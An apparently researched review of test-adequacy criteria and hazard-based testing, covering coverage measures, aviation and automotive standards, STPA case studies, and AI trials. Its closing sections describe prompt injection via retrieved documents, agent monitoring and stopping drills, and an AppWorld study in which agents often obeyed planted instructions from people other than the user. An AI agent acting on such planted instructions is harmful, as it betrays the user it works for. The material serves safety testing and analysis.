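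Gay and colleagues attribute this partly to the kind of fault. A mutant is a mistake in existing code, whereas most of the real faults were omissions, in which the developers had forgotten a feature or the specification had left an outcome unclear, and coverage cannot direct a tester to missing code. Masking also contributed, because the MC/DC tests triggered faults whose effects did not reach the program's outputs. When the researchers checked internal variables as well as outputs, 46.0 per cent of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 34.4 per cent of the random tests.

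Experiments with planted faults therefore provide little evidence about hazards that come from a missing requirement. Changing an operator in the code of a correct pump would not reproduce the mistake of designers who never thought about stopping an infusion halfway through a requested dose. Every planted fault also counts equally, so a misplaced label on a display counts as much as a missed alarm. The researchers can calculate the share of faults found because they know they planted 250, but nobody knows the total number of hazards in a real system. A more relevant experiment would remove safety requirements from a specification and count how many a hazard analysis recovered.

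### Counting neurons

Researchers began to apply coverage to neural networks in 2017, when the testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, which counts the neurons activated by a set of tests. They hoped that a network tested with high coverage would be more robust, meaning that small deliberate changes to an input would be less likely to make it err. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) checked this on 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on the results of each attack to produce the other 75. They found little correlation between coverage and robustness across eight coverage criteria. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) reported that raising neuron coverage could be counterproductive, because it made test inputs less natural and sometimes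 coincided with finding fewer faults.

Results for language models are also discouraging. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage criteria to models including BERT, an early language model from Google, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They started with 5,000 inputs that each model had classified correctly. These inputs alone activated essentially every neuron in BERT at the lowest activation threshold, and 99.9 per cent at the middle threshold. A tester who aimed for full neuron coverage could therefore have stopped before finding any errors.

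The researchers next added slightly altered inputs. Some alterations left the model's answer unchanged, as when "How" became "Htow" in a question. Others made the answer wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". If coverage were sensitive to errors, the second group should have raised it much more than the first, but the difference averaged 0.32 per cent. Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage rises mainly because the inputs are new, whether or not they cause mistakes. The models are small and old by current standards. Larger models might behave differently, but outsiders could rarely check, because measuring neuron coverage requires access to a model's internal activations.

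Coverage did better as a measure of variety, ranking test sets in the expected order in 44 of 56 cases. The expected order assumes that thousands of slightly altered copies of a few texts are less varied than thousands of different texts. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object to this assumption in earlier work on images. They showed that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images can retain most of the variety of a full test set, as measured by how the network's neurons respond.

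Kim and colleagues mainly criticize Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023 based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so extra testing lowers the score. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if the tests with smaller outputs run first and 100 if they run last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of images, the score varied by up to 10.4 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

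They also point out that most studies of neural-network coverage use deliberately altered inputs in place of real faults, and that no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists. As with planted faults, a coverage measure might respond well to misspelled words but not help testers discover that an assistant overlooks a kidney result.

Two proposals from 2026 measure more directly how well tests cover what people care about. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of harmful requests to identify patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to safety concerns, then measures how many of these patterns the tests activate. Unlike neuron coverage scores, its scores hardly rise when a tester adds duplicates or harmless questions. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) measures how well tests of AI-written programs cover the requirements in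 the prompt. Using this measure to guide test generation uncovered over 30 per cent more faults than using code coverage.

Both proposals are closer than neuron coverage to hazard-based adequacy, and they share its weakness. Somebody has to choose the harmful requests or write the prompt, and the score doesn't cover any concern that person leaves out.

### Covering situations

Alexander and colleagues proposed situation coverage for robots that must cope with their surroundings. Its large-scale form measures what a test environment contains, such as trees, parked cars or a humpback bridge. Its small-scale form measures what happens during a run, such as the robot overtaking a parked car. The difference matters because a robot may drive around a map that has a bridge and never cross it. For the dose assistant, the large-scale form would show that the test records included patients with failing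 kidneys, and the small-scale form would show whether the assistant had to use a kidney result to answer.

Their worked example is a self-driving car at road junctions. If roads can leave a junction in only four directions, there are 15 possible shapes, from a single road to a crossroads. The car might meet four types of road user: a car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. A tester could require each shape and each type of road user to appear at least once, which gives 19 cases to cover. A stricter rule would require every type of road user at every shape, which gives 60 combinations.

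Even 60 boxes leave gaps. The car might misjudge how far a turning lorry's back wheels swing out, but only if the lorry arrives from a particular direction. The boxes do not specify direction, so a tester could tick all 60 without seeing the fault. Testing each box only once relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that one case stands for the rest. As a partial remedy, Alexander and colleagues suggest testing each box several times, with random differences between runs.

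Unlike in requirement-based testing, a tester can build these situations without consulting the requirements. In another example, a delivery robot meets an ice-cream van with what looks like a missile on its roof, swerves across the road and crashes through a garden fence. Nobody would have written a requirement about such a van, but a generator that combines vehicles with odd attachments might produce one. The tester could then judge the robot's behaviour against a general rule, such as not leaving the road without good reason.

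Alexander and colleagues call testing based on safety analysis "a strong rival" to their method, because it can also show engineers that a requirement is missing. They argue that such analysis is mostly manual and handles complex combinations of events poorly, whereas a simulator can generate thousands of them. They do not claim to have shown that their method finds more problems, and they note that developers are unlikely to release data on which tests missed which faults. A simulator can also combine only the elements that someone has put into it.

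They warn against relying on any one criterion, including their own. A set of easy tests can fully satisfy a criterion, and a computer that generates tests only for that purpose is likely to produce such a set. They consider the reasons for trusting MC/DC "extremely flimsy" in themselves, but still defend its place in aviation rules because it is one part of a much broader safety effort.

### NASA's two rules

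NASA takes the same approach for software whose failure could kill people or end a mission. *SWE-219* requires "100 percent code test coverage" by the MC/DC criterion for every safety-critical component. A project that falls short must explain why and obtain a waiver. *SWE-192* requires project managers to verify by test all software requirements that "trace to a hazardous event, cause, or mitigation technique". Engineers may verify most other requirements by inspection, analysis or demonstration instead.

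The guidance on hazard tests comes close to hazard-based adequacy. Testers should use the safety analysis to identify which safeguards to verify, and should explore each hazard aggressively under both normal and abnormal conditions. One of the ten suggested measures of progress compares the number of software-related hazards tested successfully with the total number. But the guidance also calls for full code coverage, and it has no provision for stopping once every hazard has been tested successfully. Reviewers should also look for new hazards while they check the requirements, so the team may have to return to its hazard analysis.

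A safety requirement that nobody has linked to a hazard falls outside the hazard-testing rule, so the links need their own check. NASA therefore requires projects to maintain links between requirements and hazards in both directions, which lets a reviewer find a hazard with no requirement to control it.

Fault tree analysis, a form of hazard analysis, can take far less work than full verification, but NASA's guidance says that it is no substitute for testing whether software meets its functional requirements. NASA describes a fault tree analysis of about 6,000 lines of shutdown software for a Canadian nuclear plant. This took three months of work, while full verification of the software's functions took 30 years of work. The fault tree analysis found no errors, but it led engineers to add checks that made the program more robust.

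NASA acknowledges that full MC/DC can be extremely hard to achieve for a commercial operating system, and that projects often rely on the vendor's certification and track record instead. Projects should still test the critical functions thoroughly. A hospital that buys a language model is in a similar position but has no comparable certification to rely on.

### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

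The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses a problem closer to that of AI. It covers driving functions that can be dangerous even when every component works as designed. For example, a camera might mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist, and the car might brake hard on a motorway. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the function behaves safely in them.

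| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | a pedestrian crosses in good light and the car brakes | low sun dazzles the camera |
| **Unknown** | an odd vehicle that nobody considered, which the car handles well | the cyclist on the van, before anyone has thought of it |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups. When they know a scenario is unsafe, they can improve the function or restrict where drivers may use it, and then test the scenario again, which resembles hazard-based testing. They cannot write a test for a scenario they have not thought of, so the standard requires different evidence. Developers gather this evidence by exposing the car to situations they did not select individually, through long drives on public roads, simulations with randomly varied conditions and data from vehicles already in use.

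They must also decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much evidence would show that the system meets that limit. The standard sets no single figure, so each developer has to justify its own. Suppose the limit is one dangerous event per million hours of driving. By the same statistics that apply to passed tests, a team would need about 3 million hours without an event to be 95 per cent confident of meeting it. If one event occurred, the team would need about 4.7 million hours. The event would also turn an unknown scenario into a known one, and the team would then have to fix how the system handles it and test the fix. Developers continue monitoring after the car goes on sale, because some scenarios will appear only then.

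The unknown scenarios in ISO 21448 are mostly new ways of reaching a known hazard. For example, developers know that unnecessary braking is dangerous, but they lack a full list of its triggers. Random exposure therefore provides evidence mainly about within-hazard coverage. It can also reveal an unlisted hazard if the people reviewing the drives also look for dangers that aren't on their list.

NASA combines hazard tests with code coverage, and ISO 21448 combines them with exposure to situations that nobody selected. The hospital could apply both NASA rules to its dose check, which is ordinary code. MC/DC is of little use for the language model, and neuron coverage is too weak to replace it. Exposure to unselected situations is a better fit. Before physicians see any of the assistant's answers, the hospital could run it in the background on thousands of real questions and have pharmacists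 review the results and report anything that could harm a patient, including dangers that aren't on the hazard list.

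## Demonstrations that turn a hazard analysis into tests

To apply the hazard-based criterion, a team must first turn its hazard analysis into tests. Several research groups have published methods for this and tried them, mostly on vehicles. Their demonstrations show how the methods work in practice and how many tests they produce, but provide much less evidence about whether those tests find faults that other tests would miss.

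### Cruise control for a Lego robot

*A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) works through every step from hazard analysis to tests for a Lego robot with adaptive cruise control. The robot follows another robot at a set time gap (the distance between them divided by its own speed) and stops when the other one stops. A bachelor's student wrote the software in six months.

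Abdulkhaleq and Wagner considered one accident, a crash into the robot ahead. Three hazards could lead to it: the software does not keep a safe distance, it accelerates when the robot ahead is too close, or it does not stop when the robot ahead has stopped. They examined how each of the software's three commands (accelerate, decelerate and stop fully) could be unsafe. They classed a sudden stop while the robot ahead is far away as not hazardous. This is reasonable if the only concern is hitting the robot ahead, but on a real road the driver behind might crash into a car that stopped for no reason. Because the analysis left out that loss, it excluded the hazard before anyone had written a test.

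The researchers next looked for the exact conditions that make a command unsafe. These depend on the robot's speed, the time gap and the software's mode, such as "follow" or "standby". Each variable has five values, which makes 125 combinations for each command. An analyst has to judge each combination twice, once for giving the command and once for withholding it, so the three commands would require 750 judgements. The researchers used pairwise selection to cut the 125 combinations to 25, which still include every pair of values, such as each speed with each time gap, but not every set of three. From the remaining 150 judgements, they identified 32 unsafe scenarios: 18 for accelerating, 7 for decelerating and 7 for stopping.

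A tool rewrote each scenario as a requirement and then as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. For example, the robot must stop when the time gap reaches zero:

G (time gap = 0 → X (command = full stop))

G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next step".

The researchers also modeled the software's states and the transitions between them. They ran a model checker, which searches every state the model can reach for violations of a formula, and found none. Another tool then generated tests by following paths through the model until it had linked every requirement to at least one test. This stopping rule is close to hazard-based adequacy, except that the tests did not have to pass. The table shows the results for three ways of searching the model. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, while a breadth-first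 search tries all the possible next steps first.

| Search | Tests | States reached | Transitions reached | Requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 119 | 6 of 7 | 23 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Breadth-first | 24 | 6 of 7 | 17 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Both combined | 249 | 7 of 7 | 28 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

For the combined search, the paper gives coverage as both 18 of 32 transitions and 87.5 per cent, which would be 28 of 32. The breadth-first search needed only 24 tests to cover all 32 requirements, but those tests missed nearly half the transitions.

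Even the full score for requirements overstates what the tests cover. The tool links a requirement to a transition by counting the words they share, and the user sets the similarity threshold, which can be as low as 5 per cent. For example, in the paper's sample test, the robot starts in "resume" mode at 44 centimetres a second and accelerates to its desired speed of 45. The tool counts this test towards three requirements, including one that forbids acceleration in standby mode and one that forbids it when the robot is already at or above its desired speed. The robot is in neither situation when it receives the command, so the test does not create the danger that either requirement describes and would not count for them under the formal definition of the hazard-based criterion.

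### Old problems inside the new method

Pairwise selection is a form of input-space coverage, which hazard-based testing is meant to replace. The 25 combinations include each pair of values exactly once but leave out 100 of the 125 possible combinations of all three. If accelerating were dangerous only at one particular speed, time gap and mode, the analyst would have a one in five chance of considering that case. An omission at this stage matters more than a skipped test, because it can leave a scenario off the list that every later step works from. The researchers could have examined all 125 combinations for each command, but ten such variables would give nearly ten million, and they would have to select somehow.

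The model checker found no violation because, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner point out, they had built the model from the same requirements it was checked against. Such a check can catch a mistake in drawing the model but not a missing requirement.

It also can't check whether someone has translated a requirement correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is that the software must not decelerate too late when the robot ahead is too close, but the printed formula means that it must not decelerate at all in that situation. This may be a misprint, since the paper's own rule for late commands gives a different formula. Still, it shows why a person should compare the formulas with the original sentences.

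Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that their approach is practical and effective. Their demonstration supports calling it practical, at least for a small system, but not effective, because they don't report running the tests on the robot's software or finding any faults. They leave a trial on a real industrial system to future work.

### Forcing the events in a fault tree

Deriving tests from a fault tree is simpler, because each minimal cut set is already a combination of events that together cause the unwanted event. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a method, published by Kloos and colleagues in 2011, that combines a fault tree with a "base model" of the system's behaviour. The fault tree guides which tests to generate and which to run first, and the base model supplies the steps around the faults.

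The same idea works for the dose assistant. Its fault tree has two minimal cut sets: a wrong weight in the patient's record, and a disregarded kidney result combined with an overridden warning. The base model is the normal route of an order. The physician asks for a dose, the assistant answers, the physician enters the order, the dose check approves or blocks it, and the nurse gives the drug. The tester forces each cut set at the right points along this route:

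- For the wrong weight, the tester records a patient who weighs 80 kilograms (176 pounds) as weighing 176 kilograms, then orders a drug whose dose depends on weight.
- For the combination, the tester replaces the assistant's answer with the standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys, enters it, and overrides the warning.

Both tests should end in an overdose (in a simulated patient) unless a safeguard outside the tree prevents it.

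The tester can also leave out one event at a time. If the assistant disregards the kidney result but nobody overrides the warning, the dose check should block the order. If the dose is correct and someone overrides a warning anyway, the patient should be safe. An overdose in either test would mean the tree is missing a cause or a safeguard doesn't work as the analyst thought. These tests take little work and check the tree as well as the system, but they cover only events the analyst thought of.

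Abdulkhaleq and Wagner object that fault trees focus on failures of single components and work poorly for complex systems. The objection is fair, but an analyst can find some interactions by looking for shared causes, such as the wrong weight.

### Hazard-based testing for driverless vehicles

Researchers at the University of Warwick have developed the idea furthest for road vehicles. For *The Science of Testing*, Khastgir and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on driver assistance and automated driving. Two difficulties stood out in their answers about test methods: deciding what counts as a pass, and knowing whether the requirements are complete and consistent. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed supplementing conventional tests, which check whether a system meets its requirements, with hazard-based testing, which examines how it may fail. A team identifies hazards,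 creates test scenarios for them and sets pass criteria. The hazards can come from analysing the system. In *Analyzing Real-world Accidents for Test Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, Esenturk, Khastgir and colleagues suggest that they can also come from databases of road accidents.

*Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) applied the method to a low-speed driverless shuttle. An STPA of 12 control actions produced 70 unsafe control actions, 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios.

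In one example, the shuttle's path planner does not brake for an obstacle ahead. The analyst works backwards and finds that this could happen if the obstacle detector reported nothing in the shuttle's path. One possible cause is that all the sensor feeds are late. The shuttle compares its sensors with one another, but they all agree on where everything was a moment ago. A test with a single faulty sensor would probably miss this problem because that sensor would disagree with the others. The tester instead varies the shuttle's speed, the obstacle's position, the length of the delay and the type of sensor feed. The test passes if the planner registers the obstacle in the shuttle's path.

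If speed, position and delay each had ten values, covering every combination for this one cause would take 1,000 tests. A total of 3,000 scenarios therefore depends heavily on how finely the team divides each parameter and is a poor guide to how many dangers the analysis found.

The analysis also fails to link the hazard of not keeping a safe distance to "loss of life or serious injury to people", which it lists as a separate loss. It traces a complete failure to brake to death or injury through another hazard, but traces late braking only to collisions with objects, damage to the shuttle, unfinished journeys and delays. A team that ranked its tests by the severity of the loss would give late braking too low a priority.

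### Tests that deceive the driver

Another Warwick paper, *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* (2023), extends the method to safety drivers, who supervise prototypes and take over when necessary. The tester creates conditions that could lead the driver to make a mistake. In one scenario, the car is travelling at 50 miles an hour with automated driving off, and is 50 metres, or just over two seconds, from a sign that lowers the limit to 30. The tester has altered the display to show automated driving as on, so the driver may wait for the car to slow itself down.

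The driver passes by not believing the display, which is an awkward criterion because an observer cannot see a belief. A driver who was fooled might still brake out of habit, while one who suspected a fault might brake too late. The criterion also requires the driver to distrust a display that gives no sign of being wrong. It would be more useful to measure whether the car slowed in time and to treat a failure as a reason to redesign the display. A hospital could run a similar test by showing physicians a false "dose checked" message and counting how many verify the dose themselves. The Warwick researchers recommend regular psychological counselling for the safety drivers so that such tests do not affect their everyday driving.

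The project produced 635 scenarios: 276 for the brake pedal, 124 for the steering wheel, and the rest for the accelerator, the parking brake and switching automated driving on or off. The paper describes them as the "smart miles" among the 11 billion miles that, by one estimate, a driverless car would have to drive to prove it is safe. The comparison is misleading because mileage measures how often a car gets into trouble in normal use, and hazard tests cannot. The researchers used the scenarios on real roads and in simulation, but they report only the number of scenarios, not how often drivers made mistakes or what faults the tests revealed.

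### Two hazard analyses and a state model

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, went further and reported the outcomes of their tests. They combined STPA with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the car industry's usual method, which rates hazardous events by severity, exposure and how easily someone can control them. They then added a state model of an emergency, in which the car detects a hazard, judges the risk to be high, attempts an evasive manoeuvre, and either recovers or crashes. They designed their tests to reach each of these transitions.

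In the case study, a truck blocks a T-junction and an approaching car has to brake, swerve or drift around it. The researchers ran 1,880 simulations with different speeds, times to collision and levels of road friction. In the main set of 1,165 simulations, manoeuvres that involved steering avoided a crash 81 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for emergency braking alone. The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 to about 9 kilometres an hour.

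Braking alone is enough only if the time to collision is at least v/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, μ the road's friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres an hour, this is about 0.7 seconds on a dry road (μ = 1) and 2 seconds on snow (μ = 0.35). The simulations also showed that the car could usually either avoid the crash or do nothing useful to soften it. This helps someone design the manoeuvre, but it doesn't show that the hazard analysis led to better tests, since anyone who simulated the same grid of speeds and times would have found the same thing.

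Arab and colleagues report 100 per cent coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions, which they say the method achieves "by construction". A generator that works from a list will cover that list, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the simulations, which assumed that the car's sensors detect objects correctly. Under that assumption, the simulations could not produce two of the listed hazards: failing to detect a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, and swerving to avoid something that is not there.

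They also report covering the whole parameter space, compared with at most 1 per cent for older methods, but this means every feasible pairing of speed and time to collision on a dry road. When they varied friction, they fixed either the speed or the time. Crossing all 43 speeds, 46 times and 10 levels of friction would give 19,780 combinations, though some would be physically impossible. The older methods were also given few tests, while the new one ran many. With a coarse grid of 25 simulations, the researchers found the same main regions but misplaced the boundaries by up to half a second.

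Their proposed stopping rule relies heavily on input-space coverage. Tests must cover every malfunction that the analysis identified, but they must also cover

- every tracked cell in a partition of the inputs,
- the boundaries between cells, and
- every combination of values for any two (or three) influential factors.

The rule also requires a precise estimate of the success rate in each cell. Arab and colleagues show that n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests are enough for a margin of error ε and a probability δ of exceeding it. For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, that is 185 tests per cell, or more than 215,000 for the 1,165 cells in the main set. Arab and colleagues ran one simulation per cell, so the demonstration falls well short of the rule. The rule itself is sensible because it addresses coverage within each hazard, which is missing from a bare hazard list.

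### Breaking a safeguard on purpose

A passed test is useful only if it would have failed without the safeguard. In *Test suite assessment of safety-critical systems*, Gurbuz, Tekinerdogan and colleagues (2024) checked this by breaking safeguards and seeing whether the tests failed. They used openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver assistance system. The hazard was that the driver sees a wrong alert or none at all. They derived seven safety requirements and added some safeguards, including a second alert manager in case the first failed.

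They then created mutants (faulty copies) of each safeguard, mostly by changing operators in the code and in a few cases by replacing a whole component. If a test fails on a mutant, the tests have detected it. The mutation score is

detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) × 100,

where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original. The table gives the scores before the researchers improved the tests.

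| Safeguard | Tests | Mutants | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two alert managers evaluate each event | 3 per manager | 8 | 100% |
| if one manager fails, the other takes over | 5 | 10 | 80% |
| if both fail, the driver sees an error | 4 | 11 | 56% |
| if they disagree, one takes precedence | 8 | 158 | 100% |
| events that are not alerts stay hidden | 5 | 45 | 100% |
| the latest high-priority alert comes first | 5 per manager | 42 | 30% |
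| inactive alerts stay hidden | 8 | 258 | 100% |

The tests detected 494 of the 528 non-equivalent mutants (94 per cent), but they missed 70 per cent of the mutants in the code that decides which alert a driver sees when several occur at once. The researchers added two tests, which raised the detection rate for that code to 55 per cent, and then two more, which raised it to 100 per cent. They improved the other weak test sets in the same way.

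Gurbuz and colleagues kept working towards a target of 100 per cent, so the final scores of 100 per cent are not evidence that the method finds most faults. The initial scores are more informative because they show that a requirement can have several passing tests that barely check it. The paper deserves some caution because its discussion of limitations describes a Java program from avionics, whereas the alert code in the case study is in Python.

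The hospital could apply the same method to its dose check. Suppose a patient's maximum dose is 400 milligrams and the only test uses an order for 4,000. A mutant that doubles the limit to 800 would still block the order, so the test would pass and miss the fault. A test at 500 milligrams would catch it. The tester could also switch off the dose check and repeat the hazard tests. Any test that still passed would show that the assistant had answered correctly and that the test had not exercised the dose check.

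Mutation can only break safeguards that exist, so it does not reveal hazards that have no safeguard. It is a good way to check the tests for listed hazards, and a team that wants to rely on the hazard-based criterion should probably use it routinely, at least for ordinary code. A tester can't change an operator in a language model's weights to produce a comparable fault.

### The missing comparison

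None of these demonstrations compared the faults found by hazard-based tests with those found by a coverage-based test set of equal size. The comparison by Arab and colleagues comes closest, but it measures coverage instead of faults, and its test sets differ greatly in size.

Researchers who demonstrate their own method can show that it is feasible and roughly how much work it takes. Gurbuz and colleagues, for example, estimate that hazard analysis, safety requirements and safety models take about 18 hours in total, although this will vary with the system. Such a demonstration cannot show that other engineers would do as well with the method. The researchers also choose the system, write the hazard list and decide what counts as success, so the demonstration is unlikely to expose dangers they failed to imagine.

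A fairer trial would give separate teams the same system, number of tests and working hours. One team would work from a hazard analysis and another from a coverage measure, while a computer generated random tests as a baseline. An independent group would plant the faults, both missing requirements and coding mistakes, and record how much harm each could cause. The group would need roughly 100 faults to distinguish reliably between a method that finds 60 per cent of them and one that finds 40 per cent. Openpilot would be a suitable system because its code is public, so other researchers could repeat the trial.

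## Trials of hazard-based testing on AI systems

Researchers have also tried hazard analysis on language models, image generators and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Most of these trials produced a list of hazards but no tests. Other researchers ran very large numbers of tests, but chose the hazards without an STPA or a fault tree. The hazard-based criterion requires both a systematic list of hazards and tests of every hazard on it, and few studies have combined the two.

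Hazard analyses of machine learning systems rarely produced test cases even before today's language models. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving vehicles. All 31 derived safety requirements, but the survey reports test cases in only four.

### Getting past the blank page

Analysts of AI systems face the completeness problem as soon as they start listing hazards. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, applied STPA to a language model that retrieves documents before it answers. They worked with the research organization MITRE for the US Department of Defense, and imagined the system's user as an analyst who studies competitors and briefs senior managers. They found that producing "a sufficiently complete set" of hazards from scratch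 was very difficult and slow, even for experts in AI and in the subject.

Their answer was a set of six scenarios that other teams can reuse:

- a malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content
- a user puts the system to an unauthorized use
- the system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt
- nobody detects an answer of unacceptable quality
- the user cannot correct such an answer
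- the user relies on the system too much or too little.

Each scenario comes with questions that help a team rate it for a particular use. For the fictional analyst, undetected bad answers rated high for both technical risk and severity, while unacceptable content from a harmless prompt rated low for both.

Charnetzki and Pomales also suggested ways to test each scenario, depending on how much access the tester has. To test for undetected bad answers, for example, a tester with access to the retrieval software can measure whether it fetches the right passages, while one without access can ask users to spot the errors. They suggested no test that uses the language model alone for three of the six scenarios (unauthorized use, uncorrectable answers and misplaced reliance), so a hospital that relied on a model's published benchmark scores would leave those three untested.

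A template saves time, but every team that starts from it inherits its omissions. None of the six scenarios mentions an outsider who plants an instruction in a document that the system later retrieves. A team could file this under the scenario of unacceptable content from a harmless prompt, but that scenario has the lowest rating, and its suggested tests don't mention documents. Charnetzki and Pomales reported no test results and said they would continue to pilot the method.

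Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suggest stakeholders, losses and hazards for their hiking-trail app. Going through all 145 losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. However, they designed safeguards for only 3 of the 50 merged hazards, examined only one control action (data scientists changing the model or its prompts) for ways it could be unsafe, and ran no tests.

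Some of the 50 entries would be awkward to test. One is the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state, and an inspector can confirm it by looking. The entry about trails combines two dangers, so a tester could mark it as covered after one question about a nature reserve, without ever asking for a walk during a storm.

A tool that drafts a hazard list can introduce hazards beyond errors in the list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards include a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A team that uses such a tool to draft its list should at least record which model it used and who checked the result.

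*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) includes three case studies, one of which covers text-to-image models that artists use to draw storyboards for videos. Rismani held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including developers and artists. This process identified potential losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

Some of this analysis is easy to turn into a test. Developers might set the threshold of a safety filter, which screens prompts and images, too loosely and let harmful images through, or too strictly and block harmless ones. A tester could run labelled images through the filter and count both kinds of error. A pass rule for the loss of creativity is much harder to write, because someone would first have to decide how much creativity an artist should keep.

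The other two case studies covered a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies and an algorithm that doses insulin automatically. In the sepsis case, one hazard is that a clinician misdiagnoses the patient. Rismani and colleagues point out that the warning model could do well in an accuracy audit and still contribute to a death if a clinician trusts it when it is wrong. This is a good argument for testing the model and the clinician together. The researchers had unusually close access to developers, including monthly meetings for eight months on the insulin project, but they too went no further than identifying hazards and their causes.

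### When the company is part of the system

AI companies' own use of agents raises hazards that are hard to test with prompts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, pieced together from public documents, whose staff use a coding agent. The paper lists six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. A tester cannot create this mismatch with a prompt, because it depends on what the company believes about its model.

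A company could still test parts of it with a drill. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how quickly an agent can change code. Staff could plant a harmful but reversible change and time how long it takes someone to stop the agent. The researchers could not run such a drill from outside the company. They also found nobody named in public documents as having the authority to pause or restrict an agent. They accept that companies may have assigned this duty privately, which a drill could help confirm.

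Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, likewise worked backward from losses to their causes for an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. Their worked example ends at testable scenarios.

### Checking a model of the agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

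Using steps adapted from STPA, the researchers listed what each stakeholder values, restated those values as losses, and looked for behaviour that could cause the losses. This produced two requirements: emails must not include private information unless the user allows it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone affected when it changes an event. The researchers then turned the requirements into exact rules about data and the order of actions. For example, the agent must email each attendee once directly after every change.

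The study modelled the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, rather than testing a running agent. A program then searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. With no rules enforced, it quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. When software outside the agent enforced the rules, the program found no such sequence, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people.

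Within its limits, this result is stronger than any number of passed tests, because the search covers every sequence and nobody has to assume that one case stands for the others. But the result applies to a description of the agent and depends on correct labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the rule will let it through. The search also covered only two requirements. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might delete a critical event or move a high-priority meeting, but neither rule would prevent this.

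### Planting hazards around agents

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026), the largest of these trials, ran 16 models as agents on 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. Each task had up to six versions: one with no hazard, one for each of four hazards, and one with all four together. In total, there were 3,678 versions and 202,290 runs.

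The table shows the average results. The first column of figures compares each single-hazard version with the hazard-free version. The other two columns come from the runs with all the hazards together.

| Planted hazard | Earlier successes lost | Agent encountered it | Agent complied after encountering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 42.2% | 77.4% | 46.2% |
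| an app reports an error without making clear whether the action went through | 21.8% | – | – |
| a text asks for a change in an app that the task does not involve | 19.3% | 64.7% | 23.9% |
| a record contains an instruction to do something unrelated | 9.7% | 56.0% | 19.5% |

With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1, which performed best without hazards, fell from 96.6 to 56.0 per cent.

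Two features of the design would suit any hazard-based test. The hazard-free version shows whether the agent could do the task, so a failure in the other versions is probably due to the hazard. Lia and Roy Dipta also recorded whether the agent encountered the planted hazard. In 44 per cent of the combined runs, it never read the unrelated instruction. Counting those runs as successful resistance would have roughly halved the compliance rate, from 19.5 to 10.2 per cent.

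The trial also shows why testing hazards one at a time is not enough. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9 per cent did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs. The researchers treat this figure as an upper limit. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

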